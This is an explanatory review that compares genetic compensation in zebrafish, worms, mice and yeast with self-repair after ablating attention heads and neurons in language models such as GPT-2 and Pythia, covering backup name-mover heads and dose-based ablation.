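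For years, zebrafish researchers mostly studied genes by knocking them down with morpholinos. A morpholino is a short synthetic molecule, injected into the embryo at the start of development, that binds to the RNA of one gene and, in most designs, stops the cell from translating it into protein. Once researchers could cut DNA at chosen sites, they began to knock out the same genes. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) made mutants for more than 20 genes and found that few of the mutations disturbed the embryo's development. For ten genes, the mutants did not have the defects that earlier morpholino studies had reported. According to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, about 80% of the morpholino defects in this comparison were absent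 from the mutants.

One explanation is that the morpholinos had off-target effects, either because they bound to the RNA of other genes or because they were toxic. This happened with the gene *pak4*. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) inactivated the gene, got normal, fertile fish, and retracted the conclusion of their earlier morpholino studies. Those studies had passed a standard control, in which researchers supply the missing RNA and check that the defect disappears, so passing this control does not prove that a knockdown defect is real.

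For another gene, *egfl7*, the knockout misleadingly hid a real defect that the knockdown had revealed. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied this gene in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). It encodes a protein that blood vessel cells release into their surroundings. Embryos injected with a morpholino against *egfl7* had severe blood vessel defects. But mutants that could make at most a short fragment of the protein grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% of them had brain haemorrhages as larvae.

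If the morpholino had caused the defects by acting on something other than *egfl7*, it should have harmed the mutants as well. Rossi and colleagues injected a low dose into the offspring of parents that each had one working copy of the gene, so about a quarter of the embryos should have been mutants with no working copy. Of 42 embryos with vessel defects, 21 had two working copies, 20 had one, and just 1 had none. Of ten embryos that still looked normal, eight had none. The morpholino therefore caused the defects mainly by blocking *egfl7*. At twice this dose, though, 3 of 32 affected embryos were mutants, and at still higher doses the morpholino activated *p53*, a common sign of off-target effects.

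To find out what protected the mutants, Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only one differed significantly, Emilin3a, which was more than five times as abundant in the mutants and shares a functional region with Egfl7. The RNA of *emilin3a* and two related genes also increased in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos. Injecting emilin RNA along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in a significant proportion of embryos. *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (Sztal, McKaige and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in a muscle gene, *actc1b*. The mutants had only mild defects, the morpholino did not worsen these, and a paralog was more active.

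Another way to test a morpholino is to alter the short stretch of RNA it binds to. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, did this by making small mutations in a part of the gene that does not encode protein, so the mutations should do little harm. If the morpholino still causes a defect when it can no longer bind to its target, the defect must come from something other than blocking that target. Because the mutated gene still works, the fish also has no loss to compensate for.

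### From a faulty RNA to more active relatives

The knockdown embryos and the mutants both lacked most or all of their Egfl7 protein, but only the mutants increased their emilins. A shortage of the protein therefore could not be the trigger. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced the response to the mutant gene's RNA. This is the process called transcriptional adaptation, and in its best-studied form it has four steps:

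1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in the gene's RNA.
2. The cell detects the faulty RNA and breaks it down, a process called nonsense-mediated decay.
3. Fragments of the RNA, probably together with proteins that bind to them, act on genes with a similar sequence.
4. The cell transcribes these genes more. If one of them can do the mutated gene's job, the defect becomes milder or disappears.

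El-Brolosy and colleagues tested whether the response depends on RNA decay. Two mutations that created an early stop signal but left the RNA largely intact did not activate related genes. In three zebrafish mutants that did show the response, it disappeared when the researchers also disabled Upf1, a protein the cell needs for this type of decay. They also produced the response in embryos without any mutation by injecting RNA that lacked its protective cap and so broke down quickly. RNA with an added sequence that blocks the breakdown did not produce the response.

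Sequence similarity influences which genes respond. In mouse cells with a mutation in one of three genes, at least half of the genes similar to the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21% of the others. It was less clear how the breakdown of RNA outside the nucleus could affect genes inside it. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a link by knocking out genes across the whole mouse genome. The search identified ILF3, a protein that binds RNA and moves in and out of the nucleus. Without ILF3, the cells still broke down the faulty RNA but activated the related gene less. The Whitehead Institute, where some of the researchers work, reports that the response also weakened when the researchers mutated the matching sequence.

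Researchers disagree about whether decay is necessary. In their 2020 review, *Transcriptional adaptation*, Sztal and Stainier discuss experiments by Ma and colleagues in which an early stop signal seemed to be enough and injected uncapped RNA had no effect. They point out that Ma and colleagues measured the effect a day and a half after fertilization, when little of the injected RNA may have remained, whereas El-Brolosy and colleagues measured it after six hours. Their explanation is plausible, but Stainier also led the research that the review defends. In 2025, *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* still described the nature of the trigger as under debate.

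### Mutants that make no RNA

A mutant with an active paralog may be healthy because of transcriptional adaptation, but there are two other possible explanations. The paralog may already have been active enough before the loss, as in the *piezo* fish, or the missing protein may normally inhibit the paralog. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of the mouse protein RPL22, which inhibits its paralog, so mice without RPL22 make more of the paralog and have no defects in protein production.

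To distinguish these explanations, researchers can delete either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription begins. Such a mutant lacks the protein but also makes little or no RNA that could decay. The three explanations predict different levels of the related gene:

| Explanation | After blocking translation | Mutant with decaying RNA | Mutant without RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
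| Existing overlap | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Feedback from the missing protein | Increased | Increased | Increased |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Unchanged | Increased | Unchanged or slightly increased |

Zebrafish that lacked the entire *egfl7* gene had pronounced blood vessel defects and a smaller increase in the emilins. Fish without *hbegfa* RNA had slow blood circulation, and fish without *alcama* RNA had an elongated heart chamber. Neither defect appeared in mutants that made RNA from these genes but degraded it. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a similar case in worms, where three mutants with an early stop signal in the gene *unc-89* had no obvious defects, but a deletion that included part of the promoter caused growth defects and sterility.

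Deleting more of a gene can do more damage even when a smaller deletion already eliminates the protein. The method of removal can itself trigger a response, regardless of what the gene did. Zero ablation of an attention head raises the same concern.

El-Brolosy and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale in 2026. They cut 84 genes in human leukaemia cells, which typically causes the cut genes to produce faulty RNA, and compared the results with data from earlier experiments that blocked transcription instead. In 754 pairs of genes, expression of the second gene rose more when the first was cut, as transcriptional adaptation predicts. In 2,559 other pairs, it rose more when transcription of the first was blocked. They confirmed a few of the 754 pairs individually and caution that the others need the same check.

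### When a related gene responds but function does not return

Expression of a related gene can increase without that gene taking over the missing function. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation* (Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared three mutants of the worm gene *clh-1*, which encodes a chloride channel. Each mutant lacks a different part of the gene.

| Worm | Related genes | Response to touch on the nose | Body shape | Average number of offspring |
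|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | 250 |
| *ok658* | *clh-4* at 210% | Impaired | Normal | 205 |
| *qa901* | *clh-2* at 31%, *clh-4* at 47% | Impaired | Wide and short | 261 |
| *qa900* | Unchanged | Impaired | Widest and shortest | 106 |

In *ok658*, the doubling of *clh-4* may have helped preserve the body shape, but it did not restore the sense of touch. An experimenter who measured only one of these traits would conclude that the worm had compensated either fully or not at all, depending on the trait. The *qa901* mutant is harder to explain, since it had a normal number of offspring even though two related genes became less active. Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues suggest that a decrease can also compensate, but the data show only that the decrease and the normal number of offspring occurred together.

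In other cases, a gene that could compensate for a loss does not respond to it. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* reports that zebrafish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, which researchers could prevent by making the fish produce extra *smyd1a*, a paralog of the missing gene. The fish did not increase *smyd1a* on their own. An experiment therefore has to test both whether another component can replace the missing one and whether it does so without intervention.

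Compensation can also be limited to certain tissues or stages of development. Mice have three *Cyclin D* genes, which help cells divide. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe mice that lacked two of these genes and had defects only in tissues that failed to increase expression of the third. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found compensation within a gene family in human nerve cells early in their development but not later. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, by contrast, describes some zebrafish mutants in which older fish compensate and younger ones do not.

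### Buffering without a spare part

In the examples so far, a particular gene could stand in for the missing one. Sometimes researchers look for such a gene and do not find it. The mouse gene *Kit* encodes a receptor that is abundant in the developing brain. Mice born with two defective copies have severe anaemia and other problems, but their brains are almost normal. Yet when researchers removed just one copy from the nervous system early in development, the brain failed to grow properly and most of the embryos died.

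In *Compensatory gene expression potentially rescues impaired brain development in Kit mutant mice* (2023), Minei, Aoki and colleagues measured gene activity in the brains of the mice with two defective copies of *Kit*. None of the receptor genes most similar to *Kit* was more active than normal. On day 12.5 of development, 3,088 genes had abnormal activity, but activity was close to normal on days 11.5 and 15.5. Most of the genes for ribosomes, which make proteins, were less active, as were 72 of 126 genes involved in producing energy. Minei and colleagues propose that the cells survive a critical period by slowing their growth. They did not reverse these changes to see whether brain development would then fail, so the changes could instead be a harmless effect of losing *Kit*.

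A zebrafish mutant also recovered from the loss of *slc25a46*, with no sign of transcriptional adaptation. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) damaged this gene with CRISPR and found misshapen nerve fibres in the injected fish. Their descendants, which carried the mutation in every cell, had normal nerve fibres. The mutant RNA had not noticeably decreased, but the activity of many other genes had changed. Selection may have contributed, because most of the injected fish died before adulthood, and the survivors may have had other genetic variants that helped them cope.

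Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 2,863 cases in 282 wild yeast strains in which a mutation in one of a gene's two copies cut the protein short. The yeast broke down the faulty RNA, but the researchers found no clear sign that it compensated by increasing the activity of the healthy copy or of related genes. They suggest that yeast relies mostly on the general robustness of its gene networks.

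If one specific gene compensates for the lost one, knocking out both should expose the backup. If the system is buffered as a whole, there may be no such gene, and researchers have to disturb the system more broadly to reveal the buffering.

### Canalization and Hsp90

The British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed in 1942 that development is canalized, or buffered against disturbance. *Genetic assimilation of an acquired character* (1953) describes an experiment in which he exposed fruit fly pupae to heat. Some of the adults lacked a small vein in their wings. Waddington bred from these flies and repeated the treatment in each generation, and the share of flies without the vein rose. After about 14 generations, a few flies lacked it even without the heat. Waddington thought the original flies already carried genetic variants that favoured the loss of the vein, but normal development had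 hidden their effects. In his account, heat revealed these effects, and selection then brought enough of the variants together to remove the vein under normal conditions.

Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, linked this kind of buffering to Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold and remain stable, including some that carry signals during development. A small proportion of flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene, or that had eaten a drug that blocks the protein, had deformed eyes, wings, legs or other parts. The type of deformity depended on the strain, which suggested that it came from genetic variants the flies already had. After several generations of selection, the deformities became common and persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90.

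Hsp90 supports many processes at once rather than backing up any particular gene that shapes the eye or the wing. Impairing it reveals weaknesses that differ between strains. If an experimenter studied only a strain whose wings became deformed, Hsp90 would look like a wing gene. Similarly, a language model component could look specific to refusal if the refusal circuit depends on it for stable input, even though it has no specific role in refusing.

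Bergman and Siegal (2003), in *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks*, simulated gene networks and found that removing many different genes exposed hidden variation, so Hsp90 may not be special. Specchia and colleagues (2010), in *Hsp90 prevents phenotypic variation by suppressing the mutagenic activity of transposons*, found that impairing Hsp90 in flies let transposons (mobile pieces of DNA) move and cause new mutations. Some of the deformities may therefore have come from new mutations rather than hidden variation.

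In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016), Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues studied the shape of yeast cells. They found that Hsp90 tended to reduce the effects of variants from natural populations but increase the effects of new mutations. Selection could explain the difference, because it removes harmful variants whose effects are visible and leaves the ones that Hsp90 hides. The amount of hidden variation in a population is therefore a poor guide to how well Hsp90 would buffer a new mutation.

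### Sudden loss, lasting loss and changed conditions

The *Kit* mice show why it helps to compare a sudden loss with a lasting one. El-Brolosy and Stainier list several similar cases. For example, mice that lack *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, while mice that lose it only in liver cells develop a fatty liver. Part of such a difference may come from where the gene is missing, so the best comparison changes only the timing. Sudden and lasting losses can also have the same effect. In zebrafish, damaging KEOPS complex genes in newly injected embryos produced the same abnormally small heads as in stable knockout lines.

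Ablating a component while a language model runs is like a sudden loss in an organism. The model's weights stay the same, so only later components can compensate, through how they respond to their changed input. The equivalent of a lasting loss would be to train the model further after removing the component, which could let it rebuild the function elsewhere.

Testing under several conditions can reveal a function that a single test misses. Most yeast genes seem dispensable under standard laboratory conditions, but *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (Hillenmeyer et al., 2008) reports that 97% of gene deletions slowed growth in at least one of the many conditions tested. Similarly, an attention head that seems unnecessary for refusing plainly harmful requests might matter when a request is disguised, written in another language, or made during a long conversation.

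Finally, researchers need to measure what the remaining parts do as well as whether the function survives. They could not have told from the appearance of the *egfl7* mutants that their emilins had increased. For a model, this means recording how much each remaining component contributes to the refusal margin before and after the removal. But an increase alone does not prove that a component rescued the behaviour, as *clh-4* and the sense of touch illustrate. A stronger test is to block the compensatory response and see whether the defect returns. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe such an experiment on the zebrafish gene *mt2*. Of two mutants, the one whose RNA decayed more had milder defects, and its defects became more severe when researchers suppressed the decay.

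## A language-model circuit with known backups: the name-mover heads of GPT-2

Biologists know which related genes become more active in zebrafish with a damaged *egfl7*. Similarly, interpretability researchers know which attention heads normally supply the answer in one narrow task performed by GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and which heads contribute more when those are removed. The task is unrelated to refusal, but its documented backup heads show what redundancy looks like in a language model and how much evidence it takes to demonstrate it.

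### How GPT-2 picks the right name

If a text first mentions Mary and John together and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They score it by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct one. This margin plays the same role as the refusal margin does for refusal.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues identified which of the model's 144 attention heads do this. Heads in earlier layers detect that John has already appeared twice and carry this information to the end of the text. Three later heads, the name movers, attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other late heads contributed more, and eight of these are called backup name movers. The circuit also has negative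 name movers, which lower the logit of the right name, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups matter. Zeroing all three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing the same heads one at a time.

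| Heads removed | Fall in margin, single removals added up | Fall in margin, removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the total damage from removing each one alone, while for random groups of eleven heads the two amounts are roughly equal. If the name movers count as one component and the backups as another, the epistasis between them is 1.27 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 2.57 = −0.72. A threshold cannot have produced this result, because the margin is graded, so some heads must contribute more when others are missing. The eleven heads are not the whole mechanism, since without them the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts.

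Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin.

| Group | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The groups do not add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The name movers supplied 2.52 directly, but removing them reduced the margin by only 0.28, so a knockout understates their contribution ninefold. The backups accounted for 1.11 of the difference. The other 133 heads, which nobody had labelled as backups, accounted for 1.17, mostly because they stopped reducing the right name's margin.

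### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model recalls facts. When they ablated one whole attention layer, another compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Usually only a few later layers responded. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model. If such a layer lowers it less after an ablation, the output partly recovers even though no backup has taken over.

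These effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious explanation for backups, because it trains a model to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads and attributed part of the repair to normalization and part to neurons that normally counteract a head's output but do so less when the head is gone. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda selected the 2% of tokens on which the model best repaired the loss of one particular head, and listed the ten last-layer neurons that contributed most to the repair on each token. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. An experimenter looking for one backup neuron that works on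 every prompt could therefore miss most of the compensation.

Normalization can make up for the loss of a head without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the vector 10% smaller, the division makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger, so contributions that added up to 2.0 logits now add up to 2.2. An experimenter can exclude this effect by recording the divisor in the intact model and reusing it after the ablation.

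### Removing the primary heads first

Single removals rarely reveal a backup because it does little while the primary heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, S. Let z₀ be the logits of the intact model, and let z_u, z_S and z_Su be the logits without head u, without S and without both. The two effects and the score are

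δ_u = z₀ − z_u

δ_u|S = z_S − z_Su

score(u) = E(δ_u|S) − E(δ_u)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the average over prompts of the change's variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor E.

A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores above zero because its effect grows. For any single logit, the difference between the two effects is the epistasis between u and S with its sign reversed. This difference includes all the interactions between u and the heads in S, so there is no need to test each combination separately. Scoring 141 candidate heads took 283 passes over the prompts. The researcher must already know the primary heads to use this method.

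Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model alone may not be enough to find a backup. Their example is a model whose output depends on

output = c + w × [p + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, b is the activation of a backup head, w is the push towards the right answer and c is everything else. The model also has an irrelevant head, whose activation does not appear in the formula. Suppose the backup and the irrelevant head both have an activation of 1 in the intact model. Because p is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or slightly adjusting its activation changes nothing. The same is true of the irrelevant head, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish the two. Once the primary heads are removed, p is 0 and the bracket equals b. Removing the backup as well then eliminates the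 whole of w from the output, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

Real backups are not completely dormant, so Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods could find the eight known backup heads in GPT-2. The score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | Score |
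|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best estimate of that effect from the output's sensitivity to small changes | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

Two other rankings based on the intact model did about as well as the growth score. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the name movers' activity scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name scored 0.96, but that ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to.

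The growth ranking is still imperfect, with only four of the eight backups in its top eight heads and about six in its top twenty. The comparison may also be somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. On this list, their method scored 0.983 and single removals scored 0.444.

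The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to the removal of just any three heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the average score fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Normalization does not explain the result either. When they held the divisors at their intact values, the score rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 81% of their growth.

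### Blocking the response

As with the zebrafish *mt2* mutants, a stronger test is to block the compensation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their intact-model outputs, so they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from Gong and colleagues' own ranking instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

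However, a large loss does not prove that the frozen heads are the backups. Freezing heads chosen because they tend to be active alongside the name movers caused a loss of 1.97, yet removing them reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well. Freezing the known backups caused a loss of only 0.57, even though their direct contribution had grown by 1.11. Other components probably compensated for the frozen heads in turn.

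Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps instead of removing them outright.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of the backups' output, relative to the intact model | Further fall in margin from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

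The backups' output grew by almost the same amount at every step, while the output of random heads stayed within 1% of normal. If the backups became active only after the name movers failed, their output should have stayed flat at first and then risen.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of primary heads, the score agreed with how much each head contributed to the repair, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

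### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated primary component were already responding to it in the intact model. They argue that ablation makes this response visible rather than switching on a backup.

Their main experiments use four chat models that judge whether statements are true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, account for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, Ahmad and colleagues set its activation to

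a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is the midpoint between the core's values on the two partner statements, Δ is the value on the partner minus the value on the current statement, and λ is the dose. For example, suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, as if the statement were false.

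At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later components contributed to the correct verdict. Between +1 and −1, these contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The intercept, own, is the part that does not depend on the core. The slope γ is fixed for each component. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against that signal.

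One neuron in the Mistral model, for instance, has an intercept of about −0.40 on true statements and a slope of about −0.40. Its predicted contribution to the verdict is therefore −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core's signal removed and roughly 0 with the signal reversed. Because removing the signal raises this contribution by 0.40, an experimenter might call the neuron a backup, although it never supported the verdict at any of these doses.

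Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output makes words such as "true" and "wrong" more or less likely. Without running the model, they could partly predict the size of the slopes from how closely each component's input weights matched the core's output (the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model). Counterweights responded the same way in the base models, so instruction training did not create them.

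Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. At larger doses, several counterweights switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Normalization could not have caused these switches, because it multiplies all contributions by the same positive number. Ahmad and colleagues caution that normalization may matter more after an ordinary deletion, which is more likely than a swap to shrink the residual stream.

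### Why zero and mean ablation give uncontrolled doses

Replacing the core's activation with any value v is equivalent to giving the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

For the neuron with values of 3 and 1, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes it past the point where it would look false. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the existing signal. An experimenter who meant to delete the neuron's information would instead have pushed both statements towards "false".

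Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but not for every pair. If the mean is 2, the dose for this pair is 0. For another pair with values of 2.6 and 2.4, the midpoint is 2.5 and Δ is only −0.2, so replacing the value with 2 gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. In GPT-2, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs with one name mover and 40% with another. Resample ablation leaves the signal almost unchanged if the new value comes from a text of the same kind, and reverses it if the text is of the opposite kind.

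Removing the same component by different methods can therefore produce different amounts of compensation, even if the rest of the model always follows the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that partial recovery after removing a refusal direction might also come from counterweights, but they did not test this.

### Recruited spares or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2's name movers. They swapped the signal in two of them and measured ten downstream heads. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, which is called copy suppression. The next steepest was −0.13.

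Most of the seven were heads that other researchers had labelled as backups, and calling these "counterweights" can be misleading. A negative slope means that a head's contribution to the right name rises as the name movers' signal weakens, not that the head promotes the wrong name. Together, the eight backups add 0.57 to the right name even in the intact model, and they add more when the name movers' signal no longer holds them back. The copy-suppression head also has a negative slope, but that is because it works against the right name and has less to suppress once the signal is gone.

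In both accounts, single removals understate what the primary heads do, later components respond by degrees, and normalization explains little of the response. The accounts differ on what a backup does in the intact model. Suppose the name movers send a signal s, which is normally 4. A standing coupling might contribute 3 − 0.5s, which is 1 in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. A dormant spare might contribute 3 − s but never less than zero, which is 0 in the intact model and also 3 when the signal is gone. A full knockout shows that both can contribute 3 but reveals little about how their contributions rise to that level. Reducing the signal by a quarter, to 3, distinguishes them, because the coupling rises to 1.5 and the spare stays at 0.

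By this test, the stepwise results of Gong and colleagues support a standing coupling, since a quarter of the removal produced about a quarter of the response. But these results are averages over several heads and many prompts, and an average could look like a straight line even if individual heads switched on at different points. The fit of Ahmad and colleagues has a similar weakness. They checked it at additional doses that lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted the results at those doses better than a straight one. They acknowledge that a component could have almost no coupling in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

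One head in GPT-2 may be a case of this. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are deleted. In the main analysis of Ahmad and colleagues, the same head had a slope of almost zero. The difference could come from the interventions, since a swap makes the name movers promote the other name, while a deletion stops them from promoting any name. A backup that responds to whether the name movers have written any name at all would respond only to the deletion. This is far from certain, because all ten heads showed a reliable slope when Ahmad and colleagues used a different comparison value.

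Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closest to measuring the two kinds of compensation separately. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the resulting repair into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalization. After they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the repair totalled 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization made up most of the rest.

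The balance varied widely across the Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. The table shows results, in logits, for four of these models after similar amounts of direct contribution were removed.

| Model | Contribution removed | Repair from weaker suppression | Repair from other heads | Repair from MLP layers and normalization | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
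| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

In the 410M model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression, as the counterweight account would predict, but in the 1B model all of it came from other heads. Both models ended up with a slightly higher margin than before. The 12B model repaired only about a third of the damage, so a small model's tolerance for losing a head is weak evidence that a larger model would tolerate it.

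Gupta and colleagues also fixed the responding heads at the outputs they have in the intact model. In the 410M model, fixing both the copy-suppression heads and the main backups raised the loss from −0.07 to 0.73, close to the full 0.80. In the 12B model, fixing the backups alone raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the net response of the heads was only 0.07. The larger model still has protective heads, but their effect may be spread widely and partly cancelled by other heads. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in the 12B model and one in the 1B model.

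Another experiment removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it in place elsewhere. The backups hardly responded, although they had responded to full removal, so they must react to wider changes in the model and not only to the missing signal. The result doesn't establish whether the backups were dormant, because a standing coupling can also run through intermediate components. The category "other heads" may also contain counterweights, because Gupta and colleagues classed only the copy-suppression heads separately.

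A stricter test would vary the strength of the primary heads in small steps, including above their normal level, and record how much every later head contributes on every prompt. When the primary heads are amplified, a backup head that always adjusts to their output would contribute even less than usual, while one that activates only when they fail would not change.

### What a frozen network cannot do

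A zebrafish cell responds to faulty *egfl7* RNA by making more emilin RNA. While GPT-2 runs, it cannot make more of a head, and it has no mechanism that detects a missing component and triggers a replacement. When a head is knocked out, each later head applies the same formula as before to a different input. The spare and the standing coupling in the example above are both formulas that stay the same when the signal drops from 4 to 0.

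Compensation within a run is therefore fixed arithmetic, whether researchers call it recruitment or release. When the model generates a longer text, its earlier words become part of its input, so the effects of an ablation can build up from word to word. The formulas still don't change, and the compensation disappears as soon as the experimenter restores the missing component.

Some genetic cases resemble this circuit more closely than others. The *piezo* genes, which make enough channels without any adjustment, are like two heads that write the same information independently. RPL22, the mouse protein that inhibits its own paralog, is like the name movers, which suppress their backups. Transcriptional adaptation has no counterpart in a single run of the model.

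Training may explain why a model has heads that work against the right name. Gupta and colleagues found that in the smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does. They propose that copy suppression develops to correct this overshoot. The overshoot and copy suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody intervened to test whether one causes the other. If the proposal is right, compensation for lost heads is a by-product of ordinary error correction.

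### Overlapping effects in a model of cells

Removing components together can also do less damage than expected from removing each one alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports this effect in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Geneformer treats genes as tokens, much as a language model treats words. Kendiukhov removed features, which are directions in the residual stream that a second network had learned to identify, and measured the effect on features in a later layer.

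The experiment covered eight groups of three features, with one feature each from an early, a middle and a later layer. For every group, Kendiukhov removed each feature alone, each pair and all three, in 200 cells per condition. With d standing for the size of an effect, the ratio for three features is

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

A ratio of 1 means the combined effect equals the sum of the single effects. The average was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the single effects and 7 were larger. Removing the third feature after the other two usually made little further difference.

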